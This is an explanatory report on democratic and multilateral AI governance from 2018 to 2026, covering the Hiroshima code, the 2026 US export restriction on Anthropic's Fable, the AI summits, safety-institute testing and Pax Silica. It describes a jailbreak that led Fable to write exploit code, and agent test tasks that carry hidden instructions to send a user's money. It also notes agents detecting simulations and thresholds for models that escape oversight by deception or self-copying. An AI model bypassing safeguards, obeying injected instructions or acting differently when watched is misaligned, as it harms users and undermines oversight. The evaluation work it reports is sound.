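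## AI rules among democracies: the Hiroshima Process and the 2026 dispute over access

In December 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel of AI experts, similar to the one that reports on climate change. The United States stayed out until May 2020 because it feared the panel would lead to rules that slowed American companies. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, explained the change by saying that democracies needed shared principles for AI because China was using technology in ways that threatened civil liberties.

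The group started that June as the Global Partnership on AI. Its 15 founding members were the G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea. They pledged to support "responsible and human-centric" AI and to respect the AI principles of the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). China had already accepted much the same principles in June 2019, when it endorsed a G20 statement that drew on the OECD's text, so the founders must have left it out because they distrusted its government.

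The partnership's experts wrote reports on subjects such as data and the future of work, but the partnership made no rules. Most of its members also belonged to the OECD, which was doing similar work and already housed the partnership's secretariat. In July 2024 the two combined their work on AI under the partnership's name, with 44 member countries.

### What the Hiroshima code asks of developers

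After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the G7 wanted something more specific. At their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, Japan, the leaders started talks on the most advanced AI systems, known as the Hiroshima AI Process. That October they published eleven guiding principles for developers and a voluntary code of conduct with eleven matching actions. The principles state each aim briefly, and the code explains how to pursue it. Developers should:

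- find and reduce risks before release and throughout a system's life, partly through outside testing;
- watch for flaws, accidents and misuse after release;
- publish what each system can do, where it fails and what it is unsuitable for;
- share information about risks and incidents with governments, researchers and other companies;
- adopt and disclose policies for managing risk;
- protect their models and computers against theft, including by insiders;
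- help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks;
- invest in safety research;
- give priority to AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change;
- support international technical standards;
- protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code asks developers to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or attack computer systems, and whether it could copy itself, but it names no test result that should stop a release. It also asks developers not to build or release systems in ways that undermine democratic values, a commitment the Chinese government would probably not sign. But most of the eleven actions have nothing to do with political systems, and China has since made one of them, the labelling of AI-generated content, compulsory.

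Japan later invited other governments to support the process through a Friends Group, which 49 countries and regions joined at its launch in May 2024. One was the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. The G7 became less strict about whose support it accepted once it wanted its code to spread.

### What companies report

The G7 asked the OECD to design a way to monitor whether developers follow the code, and the OECD opened its reporting scheme in February 2025. A company fills in a seven-part questionnaire covering how it identifies risks, how it manages them, what it publishes about its models, how it handles incidents, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it supports and what it does for wider human interests. The OECD publishes the answers online.

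Twenty organisations filed reports in the first round, that April. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NEC, and a private school in South Korea. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer filed a report.

The reports mostly describe procedures, such as hiring outsiders to attack a company's models before release, and seldom give the results for a particular model. The OECD reviewed the first twenty reports and found that larger companies generally had more elaborate testing, and that few others had tools for marking AI-generated content.

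A developer faces no penalty for ignoring the code or departing from its own report, and the OECD does not verify the answers. The Hiroshima scheme has no inspectors like those of the Financial Action Task Force, and no equivalent of the banks that raise costs for countries the task force grades badly. It relies on companies' concern for their reputations, and the companies that care least can choose not to file. Governments could change this at little cost by refusing to buy AI systems from developers that have not reported.

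Officials have valued the process mainly for making national rules compatible. Under Japan's 2024 guidelines, companies developing advanced systems should follow the Hiroshima code. The European Union's AI Act requires those who write the EU's own code for general-purpose models to take international approaches into account. The United States instead influenced the Hiroshima code. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said the G7's code was "built heavily upon" promises that leading companies had already made to the White House, as Kraus reports.

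The process has given governments and companies a common vocabulary, so a developer can prepare much the same safety documents for Japan and the EU. But the EU can fine a developer that breaks its rules, while Japan's 2025 AI law contains no fines. Buchanan's remark suggests that the code required little new of the American companies, which had already promised to do much of what it covered.

### The retreat from safety

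By 2025 the G7's leaders were saying much less about the risks that the code was meant to reduce. Kraus points out that the word "safety" does not appear in their AI statement from Kananaskis, whose main concerns were strain on power grids and people missing out on the technology. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, listed joint work that the leaders could easily have started, such as research on testing models and sharing intelligence about AI-enabled attacks. They argued that members could have done all of this without losing their competitive advantage.

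Donald Trump's return to office explains part of the change, and the code was easier for his administration to reject because of the values in it. The code touches on misinformation, diversity and climate change, three subjects the administration wanted to remove from American guidance on AI. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticised "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas". A code limited to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would have given the administration less to object to.

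Kraus also shows that the retreat began before Trump's election. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding EU rules for general-purpose models, although France had proposed such rules about 18 months earlier. In the meantime France had become no less democratic, but it had gained an AI company to protect. The start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, warned that the costs of the AI Act could kill it.

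### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told the company by letter that it now needed a government licence before any foreign person could use either model.

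The restriction applied inside the United States as well as abroad, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the restriction covered organisations incorporated outside the country and all individuals except American citizens and lawful residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for all customers, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

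The order was an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Kirton incorrectly called it an executive order signed by Trump. Lutnick's legal grounds were a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Trump had signed an executive order on AI ten days before the letter, but it set up voluntary cooperation with companies and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

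The department often uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter also rested on a new reading of the law, because the department had told companies for years that using software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

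The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. The administration believed the company had not taken the warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

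| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | Selected partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Selected partners |

In his second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes these partners as American companies and government agencies. Their foreign employees could also use it, so the letter covered a French engineer at an approved American company but not the French government. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

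He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company had also promised American officials wider access to important new models before release.

### How the allies reacted

Mark Carney, who had already warned about dependence on foreign AI, said this was what could happen with "overreliance on certain models". In France, Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, and the nationalist Jordan Bardella both called for home-grown AI, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026). The French AI and Digital Council wrote that the "kill switch", a threat often invoked in recent months, had now materialised.

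Nine days before the cut-off, the European Commission had proposed laws to make the EU more independent by supporting European chips, cloud computing and AI. Fortune (2026) reports that one aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The proposals could not help anyone who needed Fable in June, so the EU asked for access. It negotiated with the White House rather than Anthropic, as The Next Web (2026) noted, because only the government could lift the restriction.

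### The talks at Évian

The G7 summit at Évian opened three days after Lutnick's first letter. Around the opening dinner, several delegations talked with him about a scheme exempting a small number of "trusted partners" from the restriction. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the partners might be countries or companies. Countries could be chosen by alliance or political system, while the choice of companies would depend more on their security and business ties.

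On 17 June the leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the idea, while Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international forum for testing models. Nobody made a binding commitment. Amodei was asking the government that had just shut down his products to lead the rule-making, but a coalition with agreed procedures might have protected Anthropic from a sudden order by letter.

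At his closing press conference, Macron (2026) described a similar plan in more political terms. He said that several democracies would build a "platform for discussion and cooperation" with common standards for frontier models. One of its purposes was to keep such models away from authoritarian regimes, so it would exclude China by design. He said that ministers would meet in September to finish the work.

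The leaders' written texts were more cautious. In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked their group of cybersecurity experts to share more information about frontier models but did not mention access to those models. In a passage mostly about energy, they called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions". The United States signed the statement while its restriction on Fable was in force.

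The trusted partners scheme lost its immediate purpose when Lutnick ended the restriction for everyone. In mid-July, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) still described a US-led coalition with such a programme as a "reported initiative". In November the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, relaying a *Financial Times* report). That agreement resembles supply groups such as Pax Silica more than the exemption discussed at Évian, because it concerns protecting technology, not the partners' right to use American models.

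### Did shared values secure access?

Shared values did not prevent the cut-off. Lutnick restricted all foreigners, though the regulation he cited gave him a way to separate rivals from allies. It concerns military intelligence in a set of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute had spent weeks helping to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. British users still lost the model with everyone else.

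There is also little sign that shared values restored access. American institutions regained Mythos first. Fable then returned to users in democracies and non-democracies on the same day, after Anthropic changed its filter. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

American suspicion did not depend on whether a country was a democracy either. Semafor reports that officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, apparently meaning a telecommunications company in South Korea, a democratic ally. Joe Biden's administration had been more careful to favour allies, but it did not treat all democracies alike. Its rules of January 2025 would have let 18 close partners buy advanced chips almost freely while limiting sales to many other countries, including Poland, a NATO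 member. The Trump administration dropped those rules that May.

The episode is an imperfect test because Americans lost access as well, and the restriction ended before anyone could see whether allies would have won an exemption. Allies may also have influenced Lutnick in private. And American democracy helped them find out what had happened. Bloomberg published the secret letter within four days. Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from two Democrats and two Republicans, then asked Lutnick for his evidence and his criteria for restoring access. A government that depends on Chinese AI could not expect the same scrutiny from the press and legislature if Beijing cut it off.

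### The case for a common framework

Kirton thinks the dispute makes G7 cooperation more necessary. In his view, the release of Mythos and then the loss of access to it forced every leader to reconsider what they wanted from AI rules. He proposes a common G7 approach, which he expects to benefit both American security and the companies.

Anthropic proposed a technical version of this remedy when Fable returned. Neither companies nor governments had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, meaning a technique that gets round a model's safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began to draft a scale with four criteria:

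- how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone else could discover it.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same, and low on the second because it unlocked only a narrow kind of routine security work. A government using the scale would have had little reason to cut off access for every foreigner. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, so the scores would be more credible if they came from independent testers in several countries.

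A shared scale would help with honest disagreements about danger, but it would not stop a government from acting for other reasons. To prevent that, the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to act, for instance by promising its partners notice, reasons and a chance to reply before it withdraws a model. In his second letter, Lutnick instead kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed. The allies would need to offer something in return, such as promises to protect the models from theft and to share what they learn about attacks. Such promises depend more on interests and reliability than on political values.

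The first criterion also makes China hard to leave out. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that wrote the same exploit code in Anthropic's tests, so withdrawing Fable alone could not stop an attacker from getting that help.

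## The AI summits and the network of AI safety institutes

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called a summit on the dangers of frontier AI. Governments and companies met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Sunak invited China because its companies were building advanced models, which is how an interest-based group chooses members. A week before the summit, he said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

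Some members of Sunak's party objected. Liz Truss, his predecessor, asked him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control, that nobody could expect it to keep an agreement, and that Britain should work with its allies instead. The timing was awkward, because newspapers had reported in September that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. He denied it, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

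China sent a vice-minister and signed the summit's declaration along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories agreed in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because people lost control of them. They were especially worried about cyberattacks and biotechnology. The text mentions human rights but not democracy, which made it easier for China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to sign.

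The signatories promised to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again. They also accepted that their approaches might differ, so no government had to change anything at home.

On the second day Sunak held a smaller meeting on testing AI models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants, but not China. The governments planned to work with others that had "aligned interests", but all ten countries were American allies or close partners. Britain had in effect created a wide group to discuss the danger and a smaller one to examine the models. This partly answered Truss's objection, because China gained no access to Western models by attending the summit.

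### From severe risk to growth and access

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU called for protecting "democratic values" in their own declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further on safety than anyone had at Bletchley. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reproduces both texts, the ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. Examples included a model that could meaningfully help terrorists make biological or chemical weapons, and one that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

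The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign. China's political system alone does not explain this, because Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both signed.

The ministers wanted proposals for the thresholds ready before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, had a similar deadline for publishing how they would measure and limit severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their plans in the days before the Paris summit, but the governments' statement from the summit contains no thresholds.

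France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and gave most of its attention to investment, jobs, energy and access for poorer countries. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has one short paragraph on trust and safety, which praises the earlier summits and promises more work on misinformation and transparency. China and 56 other countries signed it, but the United States and Britain refused.

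Britain and the United States refused to sign for what the Law Gazette called "contrary reasons". Twycross (2025), a British minister, later explained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with the harder questions about national security. The United States gave no official reason, but Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. He also warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments.

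India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, the first in the global South, and called it the AI Impact Summit. Nolan (2026) wrote in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that it ended with a "$200 billion boost" in investment. The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), covers affordable access to AI, skills, science, energy use and economic growth. It has a section on "secure and trusted AI" but never uses the words "safety" or "risk". It uses "voluntary" ten times. Ninety countries endorsed it, including the United States, China, Britain, Russia and Iran.

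| Summit | Countries that signed, besides the EU | China | United States | What they agreed about severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 | Signed | Signed | Catastrophic harm is possible and needs joint study |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 | Did not sign | Signed | Governments should define thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | 57 | Signed | Refused | Nothing new |
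| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 | Signed | Signed | Nothing |

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the summit's theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and includes safe use among its priorities. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

### A shared report on the evidence

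The International AI Safety Report may be the most useful product of the Bletchley summit. It reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it could cause and how well safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, chairs it. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

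About 100 experts contribute to each full edition. Bengio and a team of writers draft the text, and outside reviewers comment on it, as does an advisory panel nominated by some 30 governments, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. China's nominee for the first edition came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The writers decide on the final text. Where experts disagree, for example about how likely people are to lose control of AI, the writers describe the disagreement. They make no policy recommendations.

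This procedure prevents governments from blocking unwelcome findings. Governments on the United Nations climate panel, by contrast, approve its summary for policymakers line by line. But a government can more easily ignore a text it never approved, and the United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

The report has had some influence in China. It sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society. AI policy specialists noted in a private discussion that the same categories appear in Chinese AI law, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Chinese officials could have taken the categories from another source, but sharing them makes later talks easier.

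### Testing without China

The narrow group from Bletchley became a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Its members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) traces the network to an agreement that the ten countries and the EU made in Seoul. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

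Ties to the United States explain this list better than democracy does. Singapore, where one party has governed since independence, was in the group from the start. Kenya had become a "major non-NATO ally" of the United States five months before the launch. India, a much larger democracy that has had an AI safety institute since 2025, is not a member.

The network has published three joint tests. A pilot in 2024 led to a second exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which examined whether chatbots' safeguards work in languages such as Malay and Kiswahili. The third, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), took place in July 2025 and tested AI agents, which act by using software tools. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks.

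For the fraud and leak tests, the institutes took tasks mostly from public collections and translated them from English into eight languages. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, such as phishing and impersonation. Each agent was given 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools so that it couldn't cause real damage. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Singapore ran the agents, and people who knew each language graded the agents' behavior.

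A larger model with secret weights passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average, and a smaller open-weight model passed about 23 percent. The larger model's pass rate ranged from 33 to 57 percent across languages. In the earlier chatbot exercise, the best categories had reached about 99 percent. An agent could fail a task without doing harm, because refusing a harmless request also counted as a failure, as did being unable to use the tools properly in some tasks. The results came from a single run, and the network did not name the models, so customers could not use the results to choose a safer product.

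The exercise was more useful for revealing problems with the testing itself. Testers often use one AI model to grade another because human graders are slow and expensive. The two grading models disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the model and the language, and were usually more lenient. Both rated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A few agents also detected that they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside one.

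*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who did what in all three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya helped design the third exercise, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada, a rich country, ran a model in any of them. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and by November 2026 the researchers had found no later one. Admission to a like-minded group evidently does not guarantee much control over its work.

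In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and names Britain as its new coordinator. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from their own institutes' names. The network still has its ten members. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that they finished their first guidance for outside testers that year. The guidance covers how to choose tests, compare results and find out the most a model can do. The members plan to work on agents next.

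China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese researchers presented in Paris during the 2025 summit. It brings together existing institutions, such as Tsinghua University and the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and it represents China abroad more than it tests models. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources. If that effort grows, the world could end up with two sets of tests whose results are hard to compare.

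Leaving China out is reasonable for some of this work, because detailed tests of whether a model can help build a biological weapon could teach someone how to build one. But the fraud and leak tests relied mainly on public tasks and simulated tools, so Chinese testers could have joined them without learning many secrets. The institutes can already test China's open-weight models without permission, as the American institute did with DeepSeek's in 2025. But they can't examine models that Chinese companies haven't released, and one of those could cause an accident.

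### The United Nations route

The United Nations has taken the most open approach, since every member state has a vote in its General Assembly. In 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and an American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

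Bengio also co-chairs this panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling these agents lag behind. Like the International AI Safety Report, it makes no policy recommendations.

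All 193 UN member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that China had a very large delegation at the UN's AI meetings in Geneva that week, while senior Trump officials and the heads of the leading American laboratories were largely absent. Chinese officials and executives offered free models to developing countries at the meetings, and Xi Jinping repeated the offer a week later at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

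Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027, but the General Assembly has not yet provided for any dialogue after that. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among specialists who doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific problem, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes harm. The UN gives every country a say, but about 90 percent of AI computing power is in two countries, one of which voted against the UN's AI panel.

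### Did openness weaken the safety agenda?

Britain risked little by inviting China to the Bletchley summit. Critics feared that China would break its promises, but China, like the other participants, made almost none that it could break. In return, the Chinese government signed a warning about catastrophic harm, and Chinese experts helped to review the evidence. These gains are modest, since they don't allow anyone to inspect a Chinese laboratory. The United States, rather than China, turned against the project 15 months later.

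A stronger complaint is that the summits admitted so many countries that they lost their focus on safety. The record is consistent with this, since 28 countries signed at Bletchley and 90 in New Delhi, where the declaration left out severe risks. More members also bring different priorities. When the UN asked for views before the Geneva dialogue, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, whereas most other groups ranked safety first. A country with few computers and no frontier developer has good reason to care more about getting AI than about restraining it.

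But small groups also moved away from safety. The G7 added no members in 2025, yet its leaders left the word "safety" out of their AI statement at Kananaskis. The institutes' network removed the word from its name while it still had its original ten members. Broad membership can't explain either change. In Seoul, 27 countries as different as Rwanda, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk when the American and British governments were pushing for them.

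Changed priorities in Washington and among the hosts explain more. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. France wanted investment and had its own AI company, Mistral, to promote, and India wanted wider access to AI. Each host drafted the agenda and chose a new name for its meeting. In Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, the economist Abdel-Hameed Nawar argues that the United States rejected the Paris text because it might have led to international constraints, and accepted New Delhi's because it was purely voluntary. The Paris text was also non-binding, but it supported the UN's plans for AI governance, while the New Delhi text stressed national sovereignty. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, said there that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

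The breadth of the summits probably mattered more once the United States, the largest AI power, stopped asking for safety commitments, because most of the remaining governments wanted something else. A better test of the effect of breadth would be a wide summit at which both the United States and the host wanted limits on dangerous models. There has not been one since Seoul, and even there China did not sign.

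## Pax Silica and China's AI organisation: groups built on supply and access

As the AI summits moved away from safety, the United States and China each started an AI group. Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, brings together countries that can help make and run AI hardware. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China founded in July 2026, mostly attracts countries that want affordable AI. Both are interest-based groups, but their members come together over what they can supply or hope to obtain, rather than over a shared interest in preventing an accident.

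### Why supply favours leaving rivals out

A group that wants to reduce a common risk gains by admitting a rival, as in the earlier example of two AI developers.

Countries that control the supply of a scarce good can often get more of it by serving each other first. Suppose the world's factories make 100 advanced chips a month, a group of friendly countries wants 80 and a rival wants 60. If everyone gets the same fraction of what they ask for, the group gets about 57 and the rival about 43. If the group controls the factories and serves its members first, it gets all 80 and the rival gets the remaining 20, which the group can also threaten to withhold.

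When a group excludes a rival, chipmakers lose customers and the rival has a reason to build its own factories. The rival may also control something the group needs. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and in 2025 it restricted exports of them. So although both sides want secure supplies, each side's efforts to get them can make the other feel less secure.

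### Who joined Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its membership grew from seven governments to 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a Washington technology institute. The table shows the 24 governments that had signed by the end of the June summit.

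| When they signed | Members | Examples of what they can supply |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | American chip designs, South Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking materials, Australian lithium |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Energy and money to invest |
| February 2026 | India | Engineers who design chips |
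| Before the June summit | Finland, Norway, Philippines, Sweden | Nordic telecoms equipment, Philippine nickel |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | Dutch chipmaking machines, Chilean copper, the Panama Canal |

Taiwan dominates chipmaking, but Tanner and colleagues report that it only endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement. This is probably because most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state.

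At a January event held by the Hudson Institute (2026), a Washington research organisation, Helberg described the members as partners with abilities that others lack. Members did not have to be democracies, since Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies without elected governments and Kazakhstan has never had a free presidential election.

Usefulness does not fully explain the list either. A member needs something to offer, but Washington also has to want it in the group. Canada has large mineral reserves and some of the world's best AI researchers, but it was not among the 24. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, a mostly favourable analysis, mentions the absence of Canada and Mexico among the criticisms of the group. China could supply more rare earths than all the members together, but one of the group's main purposes is to reduce dependence on China.

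### What the members have promised and done

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full founding declaration of Pax Silica with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The closest the declaration comes to a test of values is a preference for "reliable partners and suppliers committed to fair market practices", which concerns how countries trade. It doesn't mention democracy or human rights. The signatories "encourage" joint projects and "intend" to cooperate on security, but they accept no penalties or deadlines.

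One of the Pax Silica declaration's more specific promises is that members will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. Six months later, the United States cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's Fable 5. The restriction was still in force on 25 June, when the EU joined Pax Silica. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission said membership would create new opportunities for European business. The declaration gave the EU no right to the model, because members had promised only to try to provide access.

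The group's projects are at an early stage. In March the State Department announced it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, factories and chip supply. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that the government had set aside or spent by mid-November.

The most developed project is a system for checking cargo, starting in Panama. It would compare shipping records with customs declarations, use AI to flag suspicious shipments and speed up the rest. The State Department offered up to $50 million for it, and applications closed in August, but Bureaucracy Times found no confirmed winner.

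The plan for the Philippines is an industrial hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people had protested against it. A government may see land as its contribution to the group even when the people who live nearby see only harm in the project.

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Early reports counted only eight partners, leaving out Singapore. The signatories agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and planned five working groups, including one on protecting technology from theft and disruption. The text creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's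 *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

### Security of supply, and leverage

Helberg justifies the group by arguing that no country makes AI hardware alone. According to Open Magazine, he told the *Financial Times* that a chip's designers, production equipment and departure port may each be in a different country. A theft or blockade at any stage can stop production everywhere, so members gain from protecting one another's factories and ports.

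ORF America adds that the arrangement is flexible. The United States makes a separate deal with each partner based on what that partner does best, which avoids the long negotiations of a larger treaty. But most partners have little protection if Washington changes its mind, because their agreements are with the United States more than with each other.

Some members also hope for leverage over outsiders. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some commentators saw the group as a "club" whose members could control chokepoints, the stages of chip production that only a few companies can carry out. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But controlling a chokepoint doesn't guarantee influence inside the group. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, a Spanish analysis, describes Europe's bargaining position as weak despite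 ASML.

The State Department calls the partnership positive-sum and denies that it aims to isolate anyone, according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's official Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle" that will raise costs, slow innovation and drive customers away from its own companies. The costs are real, but China's controls on rare earths impose the same kind of costs on everyone else.

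Chip factories and mines often take five to ten years to pay off, but the Trump administration has only about two years left. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* argues that companies and governments won't make such long-term investments unless American trade policy becomes more predictable. In the repeated game, the risk of a sudden new tariff lowers δ, the weight members give to future gains.

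### What 29 countries signed in Shanghai

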